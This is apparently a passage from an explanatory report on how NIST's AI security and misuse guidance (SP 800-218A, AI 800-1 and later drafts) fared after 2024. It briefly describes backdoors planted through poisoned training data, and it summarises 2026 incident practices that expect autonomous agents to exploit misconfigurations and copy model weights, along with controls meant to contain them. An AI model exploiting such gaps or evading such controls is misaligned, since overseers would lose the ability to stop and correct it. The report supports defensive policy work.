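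If the altered data gets past these checks, later tasks offer less protection, since a model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests. The most useful defense may then be one that doesn't depend on finding the backdoor. PW.1.1.C2 suggests checking that a model doesn't make significant security decisions without a person involved. A programmer who has to approve each change could still catch bad code that the model approved. But PW.1.1.C2 is a consideration rather than a recommendation, and programmers may become less careful with code that the model has approved.

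Suppose a customer reports a break-in and the company traces it to code that the model approved. The company can go back to the original open model, which removes the backdoor along with the useful fine-tuning, but it needs the data it trained on to find the cause. By then the publisher may have regained the account and restored the clean dataset, so the company's own copy could be the only evidence. Keeping that copy is only a consideration under PS.1.2, and PS.3.1, which covers archiving the records behind each release, has a low priority. A company that followed only the high-priority recommendations might therefore be unable to explain what went wrong.

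The company's customers can't repeat most of these checks because they receive a finished product and may never see the dataset. They could ask for the records the company kept under PW.3.2, but those would accurately list the real publisher and wouldn't show that someone else had controlled the account.

### What the profile leaves out

Booth and colleagues exclude the deployment and operation of AI systems from the profile. It can help a company build an email assistant, but it doesn't cover running one day to day, such as deciding which employees may connect it to their inboxes. The boundary is blurry, because the profile's recommendation RV.1.1.R1 is to log and analyze all of a model's inputs and outputs to detect problems. A developer can do that for a service it runs itself, but usually not for software on a customer's computers. NIST has since begun separate work on security controls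 for AI systems in use.

The profile also covers only cybersecurity. Booth and colleagues list privacy, intellectual property and bias among the other risks organizations should manage, and refer readers to other NIST documents. Bias appears in PW.3.1, but its stated purpose is to keep out data likely to harm the model's cybersecurity.

Misuse can occur without any flaw of this kind. A developer could protect its weights, check its data and fix every reported vulnerability, then release a model that writes fraudulent emails on request. AI 800-1 deals with such misuse, so a developer of a powerful model would need both documents.

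### What changed between the draft and the final version

Booth and colleagues took comments on the April 2024 draft until 2 June. OpenPolicy (2024), a company that connects businesses with policymakers, reproduced most of the draft's tasks in its comments, next to its own proposed wording. The final version differs from the draft in several ways.

| Task | April 2024 draft | July 2024 final version |
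|---|---|---|
| PW.2.1, design review | By an independent person, automated tools or both | By both |
| PW.3.1, data checks | Verify the origin and integrity of all data | Verify integrity, and origin when known |
| PW.3.2, data records | Track the origin of all data | Track it when known, and document which data have no known origin |
| PS.1.3, weights | Suggests encryption, approval by several people and air gaps | Also suggests hashes and digital signatures |
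| PW.8.2, testing | No advice on when to retest | Retest after retraining or adding data sources |
| RV.2.2, response | Be prepared to return to an earlier model | Set criteria for doing so and for stopping use |

The changes to PW.3.1 and PW.3.2 made the profile more realistic, because a developer that collects billions of web pages can't establish who wrote each one and so could never have fully met the draft's standard. However, a developer can now train mostly on data of unknown origin and still follow the profile, as long as it documents that fact. Most of the other changes made the advice more demanding or more specific.

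OpenPolicy asked for much more automation and continuous monitoring. NIST added continuous monitoring of training pipelines and a suggestion to automate tests, though OpenPolicy's request may not have prompted these changes. NIST still recommended "periodic" audits, where OpenPolicy had proposed continuous ones, and did not add automated agents to its examples of threats. OpenPolicy works with security companies that develop monitoring tools and would benefit from more demand for them. That doesn't make the advice wrong, but continuous audits would be expensive for a small developer. OpenPolicy also asked NIST to cover risks beyond development, but NIST kept them out of scope.

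The Messaging Malware Mobile Anti-Abuse Working Group (M3AAWG), an industry association, suggested organizing the profile around an AI development life cycle, because building a model involves steps that ordinary software doesn't. In the final version, NIST used the general software life cycle for consistency with the SSDF and encouraged organizations to adapt it to machine learning. This makes the profile easier for companies that already use the SSDF to adopt, but data scientists have to look for advice on training models under headings written for programmers.

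M3AAWG also pointed out that most organizations won't build their own models and will depend on outside suppliers. It called more detail on managing those supply chains "essential". The final version includes the task on acquired models and the advice on dividing responsibility, but it gives no procedure for a buyer whose supplier refuses to share its records.

M3AAWG also asked for guidance on AI tools that write code. In the final profile, NIST treats human-written and AI-generated code alike, assuming that developers should check all code before using it. That assumption is sensible, but it doesn't solve the problem of how to check code when a tool produces it faster than people can review it.

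### Federal attestation rules

The profile is voluntary for companies, but for a time the SSDF had more force. President Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity in May 2021, and NIST matched clauses in section 4(e) of the order to SSDF tasks. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-22-18 in 2022 and updated it with M-23-16 in 2023. The memoranda required agencies to obtain a statement from software producers about their secure development practices before using certain software. Companies vouched for their own practices on a form written by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) calls it the "Common Form".

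These requirements did not include the AI profile. Both memoranda were older than the profile, and its final version mentions the SSDF's role under the 2021 order but describes no such role for the profile. AI products weren't exempt, though. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026) describes the policy as covering sellers of software and of products containing it. An AI company could therefore have had to vouch for how it developed its code without saying whether it had checked its training data for poisoning, since SSDF version 1.1 has no such task.

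Biden planned to strengthen the attestation system in Executive Order 14144, which he signed on 16 January 2025, four days before leaving office. Companies would have had to submit attestations in a machine-readable format for central validation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order Sustaining Select Efforts to Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity*. Validation would have addressed the system's main weakness, which was that companies vouched for themselves. President Trump removed sections 2(a) and 2(b) of that order on 6 June 2025 through *Executive Order 14306* (2025). This ended the plan, but OMB's existing requirement remained until January 2026.

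#### The draft of SSDF version 1.2

Trump's order also directed NIST to update the SSDF. *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), a draft released in December 2025, proposes two new practices. PO.6 covers continually improving a company's security processes, and PS.4 covers delivering updates reliably, for example by releasing them in stages and letting customers undo them. The draft also drops version 1.1's appendix on the 2021 order.

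The newer version of the SSDF includes none of the six tasks that NIST created for AI. This keeps the SSDF general, but the AI profile remains tied to an older version and has no AI-specific advice for the two new practices. Reliable updates matter for models too, since a new model version could break a customer's product or weaken its safeguards.

The numbering is also a problem. NIST retired the number PW.3 in an earlier revision of the SSDF, then reused it in the AI profile for checking data. In the draft of version 1.2, PW.3 is still retired, and PW.3.2 only refers to the task on third-party software. A contract that required "PW.3.2" without naming the AI profile would therefore be ambiguous.

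NIST planned to finish version 1.2 by 31 March 2026, but its project page, *Secure Software Development Framework SSDF*, still listed version 1.1 as final when it was last updated on 13 April. The page also listed the AI profile as final, so NIST had not withdrawn it after the revocation of Biden's AI order or the release of the new draft.

#### OMB's 2026 policy

OMB ended the attestation requirement on 23 January 2026, when its director rescinded both earlier memoranda in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). He called the processes they imposed "unproven and burdensome" and objected that they neglected insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware and develop their own policies for checking that it is secure. They may continue to use the attestation form, and may contractually require suppliers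 to list their software's components on request.

Vought lists the SSDF "and associated appendices" among the resources that agencies can consult. He doesn't name the AI profile, which is a separate publication rather than an appendix, but agencies are still free to use it.

The new policy has some advantages for AI, because the old form was a poor fit. An agency buying a model can now focus on where the model's data came from and how its weights are protected, instead of collecting a general statement about software. For example, it could require a supplier to follow task PW.3.2 of SP 800-218A and hand over the resulting list of training data with no known origin. But a small agency may lack the expertise to set such requirements, and companies may face different demands from each customer.

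## What happened to the guidance after January 2025

AISI released the second draft of AI 800-1, the misuse guidance, on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. NIST has neither finished nor withdrawn it since, whereas OMB ended its attestation rules with a public memorandum. The documents that were already final stayed available, and AISI changed its name twice. NIST also began a series of new publications, which address parts of the misuse guidance but not how a developer should decide whether to release a model.

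### From the revocation to the AI Action Plan

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, in an order that rescinded dozens of Biden's actions. On 23 January he signed a replacement, Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and described certain earlier AI policies as barriers to innovation (Federal Register, 2025).

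Trump also told three senior advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order. If the advisers found that an action was inconsistent with the new policy or an obstacle to it, the agency responsible had to suspend, revise or rescind it, or propose doing so. NIST's whole July 2024 package was open to this review. But voluntary advice is hard to describe as an obstacle unless a legislature makes it compulsory, which SIIA had feared would happen. Trump's order didn't require the advisers to publish their findings, so NIST could let a document lapse without any public decision.

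NIST kept collecting comments on the second draft after Biden's order was revoked, although the Federal Register notice had invited them under section 4.1(a)(ii) of that order. When NIST updated its page about the draft on 4 February, 15 days after the revocation, it left the 15 March deadline in place. The Institute for Security and Technology dated its letter 14 March.

The institute was losing people at the same time. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025, and news outlets reported that month that NIST was preparing to dismiss hundreds of recent hires, including some at the institute. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reports that the institute took no part in that winter's AI summit in Paris. NIST (2025) listed acting heads for at least six of its offices in a June presentation, including finance, legal affairs and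 standards coordination. Acting heads are common after a change of government, though, and the list doesn't show how many of the people who wrote AI 800-1 were still there.

Axios reported on 29 May that the administration wanted to call the unit the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. An early draft of the press release gave it largely the same responsibilities as before. The unit became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June, according to Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI)*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name, which left out the word "safety". A week earlier, he had described the unit's work in terms of safety, saying that people wanted somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?", and had promised that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

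On 23 July the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which Trump had requested in Executive Order 14179. The plan contains 17 tasks for CAISI, according to Longterm Wiki. One was to work with other agencies and the models' developers to evaluate advanced models for national security risks. The White House also wanted NIST to help prepare for AI incidents, and to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. It did not ask NIST to finish AI 800-1.

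### The change to "super intelligence"

The unit's present name comes from *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that Trump signed on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026), the order, numbered 14434, directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications and in documents other than statutes. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*), which made it due by 28 November.

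The next day, NIST changed the heading of its AI topic page to "Super intelligence", but the menu below still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework". By October the unit was publishing as CAISSI, a name that includes "Super Intelligence".

Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than any person, but NIST's new documents use it for much the same systems that the old ones called "AI". For example, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, defines an "SI agent" as a system that can take in information and act by itself toward a goal, which many existing products can do. Anyone looking for NIST's guidance now has to search for both terms, because acts of Congress and documents from before the order still use "AI".

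### The status of AI 800-1 in December 2026

AI 800-1 is still a second public draft. As of 5 December 2026, NIST's list of AI news includes two later documents in the same series, AI 800-3 and AI 800-4, but no final version of AI 800-1 and no notice of its withdrawal. A March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) called the guidance "an active and current initiative" as of August 2025, but no third draft has followed. AISI took less than six months to turn the first draft into the second, but almost 21 months have passed since the last comments were due.

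NIST's numbering gives another small hint. The attack taxonomy, AI 100-2, became SP 2400-102 in the November 2026 draft. On the same pattern, the misuse guidance, AI 800-1, would become SP 2400-801, but NIST has given that number to the draft on uplift studies announced in its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). NIST may simply have restarted its numbering.

Developers can still use the draft, but they can't accurately describe it as guidance NIST has adopted. A buyer who writes it into a contract should name the second draft and its date, because the first draft has the same document number but different recommendations.

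#### The authority that remained

AISI had cited three sources of authority for the second draft, and Trump revoked only one of them in January 2025. The National AI Initiative Act stayed in force because it is a statute. According to the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, the act also added section 278h-1 to Title 15. That section requires NIST to support voluntary standards and develop a framework for managing AI risk, which gives it enough authority to publish advice on misuse but doesn't oblige it to do so.

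The other source was the assignment that Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 gave the institute. Neither of Trump's two January orders revoked the memorandum, but on 20 January he told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind, so its standing was uncertain from the start of his term. Even if the assignment is still in force, a memorandum of this kind is an instruction within the government, so a company or campaign group would have little prospect of getting a court to order a final AI 800-1.

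NIST therefore didn't need Biden's order to continue. What it lost was a deadline, and a president who wanted the result.

### Why the documents fared differently

| Document | Stage in January 2025 | Response to the order? | Main subject | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-218A | Final | Yes | Security | Still final |
| AI 600-1 | Final | Yes | Many risks, including disinformation | Still final |
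| Dioptra | Released | Yes, but begun earlier | Testing under attack | New versions in 2026 |
| AI 100-2 | 2024 edition final, revision unfinished | No | Security | Revised edition in March 2025, new draft in November 2026 |
| AI 800-1 | Second draft | Yes | Misuse | No further version |

SP 800-218A and AI 600-1 came directly from the order and are still final, so dependence on the order can't be the whole explanation. NIST kept AI 600-1 even though disinformation is one of the 12 risks it covers and the White House wanted references to misinformation removed from the parent framework.

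Being final clearly helped documents survive, because an agency has to act to withdraw a finished document, whereas a draft lapses if no one works on it. But NIST published a revised edition of the attack taxonomy in March 2025, two months after the revocation, so it could still finish work that was under way when the administration changed.

Neither the responsible unit nor the subject explains much of what happened to the guidance. CAISI, the former safety institute, has published drafts on benchmarks and uplift studies, which it would not have done if the administration had wanted it to stop writing guidance. NIST says on its current page that CAISI's evaluations will focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", the same fields that AISI covered in the appendices to AI 800-1.

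A better explanation is the kind of advice in AI 800-1. The taxonomy helps people name attacks, and SP 800-218A helps a company protect its own product, which the company wants to do anyway. In AI 800-1, AISI also advised developers to delay a model, restrict who could use it, or halt work on it if thieves might get the weights. An administration that had promised to remove barriers to innovation had less reason to endorse that advice. The draft was also unfinished, so nobody had to take responsibility for dropping it.

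This is an inference from five cases, and AI 800-1 differs from the others in several ways at once. Simpler causes could have had the same effect. The people who knew the draft best may have left, or CAISI may have had no staff to spare after the White House gave it so many other tasks.

### Measurement

Objective 4 of AI 800-1, on measuring misuse risk, has had the most direct successors. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft of AI 800-2, on which CAISI took comments until 31 March 2026. The draft covers tests that software can run and grade on language models and agents. AISI had treated such tests mainly as a first check that takes few resources.

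AI 800-3 is about the statistics of these tests. As Executive Gov explains, it distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, which is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions from which the set came.

Suppose a model takes a 100-question test many times and always gets the same 60 questions right and the other 40 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 60%. If the questions are a random sample, the standard error of its generalized accuracy is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 4.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%. Repeating the test wouldn't narrow this interval, but using 1,000 questions would narrow it to about 57% to 63%. An attacker won't ask the benchmark's questions, so a developer estimating misuse risk needs to use generalized accuracy and account for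 its much larger uncertainty.

NIST also recommends generalized linear mixed models for this kind of analysis. In a simple version, the probability *p* that a model answers a question correctly depends on the model's ability *a* and the question's difficulty *b*:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b*

A model with an ability of 1 would answer a question of difficulty 0 correctly about 73% of the time, and one of difficulty 2 about 27%. The evaluator treats the difficulties as a random sample from a wider range and estimates them together with the models' abilities. If the assumptions fit the data, this method measures uncertainty more precisely than a plain average and also shows which questions are hard. That would help with tests like FrontierCyber, whose difficulty labels proved unreliable.

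The uplift draft of 24 November 2026 is closest to the original purpose because it covers the kind of test that AISI considered most direct. NIST is also working on more general test methods. In *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST asked for comments on AI 200-2, a draft framework for evaluations across many fields.

These documents can make a developer's measurements more reliable, but the developer still needs a limit to compare those measurements with when deciding whether to release a model.

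### Tests by the government

CAISI also tests models itself, whereas AI 800-1 could only recommend that developers test theirs. The institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, and voluntary agreements with developers are still part of CAISI's mission. CAISI also studies foreign models. It evaluated the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It supports evaluations of AI that the government is considering buying, under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies.

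An agreement lets government experts examine a model before its public release, which is the kind of cooperation AISI had wanted for chemical and biological threats. But each test covers a single model from one company, and other developers learn how to run their own tests only if CAISI publishes its methods.

Trump extended the approach on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They also had to set up a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other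 trusted partners.

Several ideas from AI 800-1 reappear in the order. Schuett and colleagues had asked AISI for capability thresholds, and AISI had suggested giving strong cyber models to trusted defenders first. Trump also ordered the creation of a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, which Project Glasswing had trouble with. However, the director of the NSA decides which models are above the threshold, and NIST's director is only one of the officials to be consulted. The threshold covers cyber abilities but not biological or chemical ones, and the test is classified, so outsiders can't examine it. Trump wrote that nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory license for new models, so a developer may release a covered model without taking part.

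### Security controls

NIST's security staff have meanwhile been adapting their general guidance to AI. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, published a preliminary draft, IR 8596, on 16 December 2025. They apply NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general method for managing security risks, to three areas:

- *Secure*: protect the components of AI systems.
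- *Defend*: use AI to improve an organization's own defenses.
- *Thwart*: resist attacks by people who use AI.

The third area concerns the same attackers as AI 800-1 but gives the work to their potential victims instead of model developers. For example, a criminal might use a model to write convincing emails to a hospital's staff. Under AI 800-1, the model's developer looks for ways to prevent this misuse, while under the Cyber AI Profile, the hospital prepares for the emails. The hospital's precautions would work whichever model the criminal used, including a stolen one or one with no safeguards. But every potential victim has to take them, while a developer can block a type of misuse once for all its users.

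The profile is still a draft. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2026 meeting that gathered advice for the next version. Participants asked for a consistent AI taxonomy, worked use cases and guidance on specific risks. They also discussed how to keep the profile stable when the technology changes faster than NIST can revise a document.

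At the same workshop, NIST presented a more detailed project, the control overlays for securing AI systems. *NIST Issues Special Publication for Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (Collins, 2025) had covered the project in August 2025. The overlays draw on SP 800-53, NIST's catalog of security and privacy controls, such as limits on who can open a file. Each overlay selects controls from the catalog and adapts them to one kind of system. Federal agencies already have to use the catalog for their own systems, so an overlay could affect their daily work more than a new framework would.

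This work continues Objective 3 of AI 800-1, which covers protecting a model from theft. So does a draft of SP 800-239, which covers the buildings and computers that run AI. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, NIST invited comments on the draft until 25 September 2026. Neither the work nor the draft would stop a paying customer from misusing a model.

### Incidents

Objective 6 of AI 800-1 covered monitoring and response after release. NIST's AI 800-4 surveys current practices and challenges in monitoring AI systems after deployment, based on workshops with practitioners and a review of research. It does not set out steps for developers to follow.

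NIST explored the subject further at a workshop on 14 May 2026, which more than 400 people attended. On 2 November it described the results in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced a report, IR 8621. The report covers attacks on AI systems and harm from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions", so misuse is still explicitly within NIST's remit. NIST cites the AI Action Plan as the reason for the work. NIST's plans include updating its general guide to incident response and clarifying who is responsible among developers, deployers and users, a question AISI had left open in 2025.

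The most detailed of the new documents is the *Key Practices* that CAISSI published in October 2026 with the NSA and CISA. It has ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They are mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Among other things, a developer should:

- give an agent access only to what its task requires
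- limit its network connections to an approved list where possible
- restrict channels through which it could copy model weights
- build a way to stop it quickly
- test these controls with people and AI systems playing the attacker

NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". This assumption is more pessimistic than any in AI 800-1, whose second draft excluded accidental harm.

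The new practices deal with control incidents, in which nobody directed the agent's action, so they exclude deliberate misuse. If a criminal tells an agent to break into a company's network and it does, the practices apply only indirectly, for example because the company can still shut the agent down.

The October practices ask for more than the second draft of AI 800-1 did in two respects. The three agencies define near misses and ask developers to set criteria and severity scores for them, whereas AISI had dropped "hazards" from its advice on reporting. They also advise developers to work with independent outside auditors and evaluators, while AISI had softened its advice on this.

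### What the successors cover

| Objective of AI 800-1 | Main later work | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify risk | Cyber AI Profile, from the target's side | Threat profiles and forecasts by the developer |
| 2. Plan | Federal threshold for cyber abilities | A developer's own limits, and any threshold for biology or chemistry |
| 3. Protect the model | Control overlays; SP 800-239 | Advice on when a model is too dangerous to build without better security |
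| 4. Measure | AI 800-2, AI 800-3 and the uplift draft; CAISSI's own tests | A way to combine the results into an estimate of misuse risk |
| 5. Mitigate | Early access for government and trusted partners | How to choose safeguards and judge whether they are adequate |
| 6. Monitor and respond | AI 800-4; IR 8621; the October practices | Detailed advice on detecting misuse by customers |
| 7. Disclose | Reporting stage of the October practices | Regular public reports on tests, safeguards and release decisions |

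Most of the gaps concern decisions a company makes about its own model before release. A company that wanted NIST's advice on those decisions in December 2026 would still have to use the January 2025 draft.

Some of the successors are also drafts. A NIST document can remain a draft indefinitely, as AI 800-1 has, and the same could happen to the uplift guidance if priorities changed again.

### A loss of safety guidance, or a new focus?

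Critics of the shift can cite the government's own words. When Lutnick renamed the institute, he complained of regulations imposed "under the guise of national security" and said that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards", although the standards had always been voluntary. CAISI's mission still includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", which is more a job for trade officials than for a laboratory. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that the institute's new agreement with its research partners no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness. One researcher who worked with the institute told *Wired* that the government had stopped valuing these things.

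AISI wanted developers to estimate a model's dangers before training it, because a finished model can be stolen. At that stage there is no model to test, so if evaluators deal only with what CAISI calls "demonstrable risks", they may start too late. But the phrase may just mean that CAISI prefers evidence to speculation, and its examples include biological and chemical weapons, which are the usual reasons for worrying early.

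Others consider the change mostly one of name. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed it in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and credited support from both parties. Much of the unit's work since then supports this view. It still tests models for the dangers that AISI considered most serious, has published more documents on measurement than AISI did, and in October 2026 took up the loss of control over agents, which several groups had unsuccessfully asked AISI to cover in 2024.

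The change was a refocusing of which dangers the government studies, but a loss in the advice that developers get. An uplift study run to NIST's specifications can show that a company's model doubles a novice's chance of completing a dangerous procedure. But the only guidance the company has on what to do next is its own safety framework, if it has one, and a draft that NIST has not revised since January 2025.

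Part of that loss happened under Biden, when AISI softened the second draft, for instance by dropping the request for risk thresholds. A final version based on that draft would still have given developers a fuller method than they have now.
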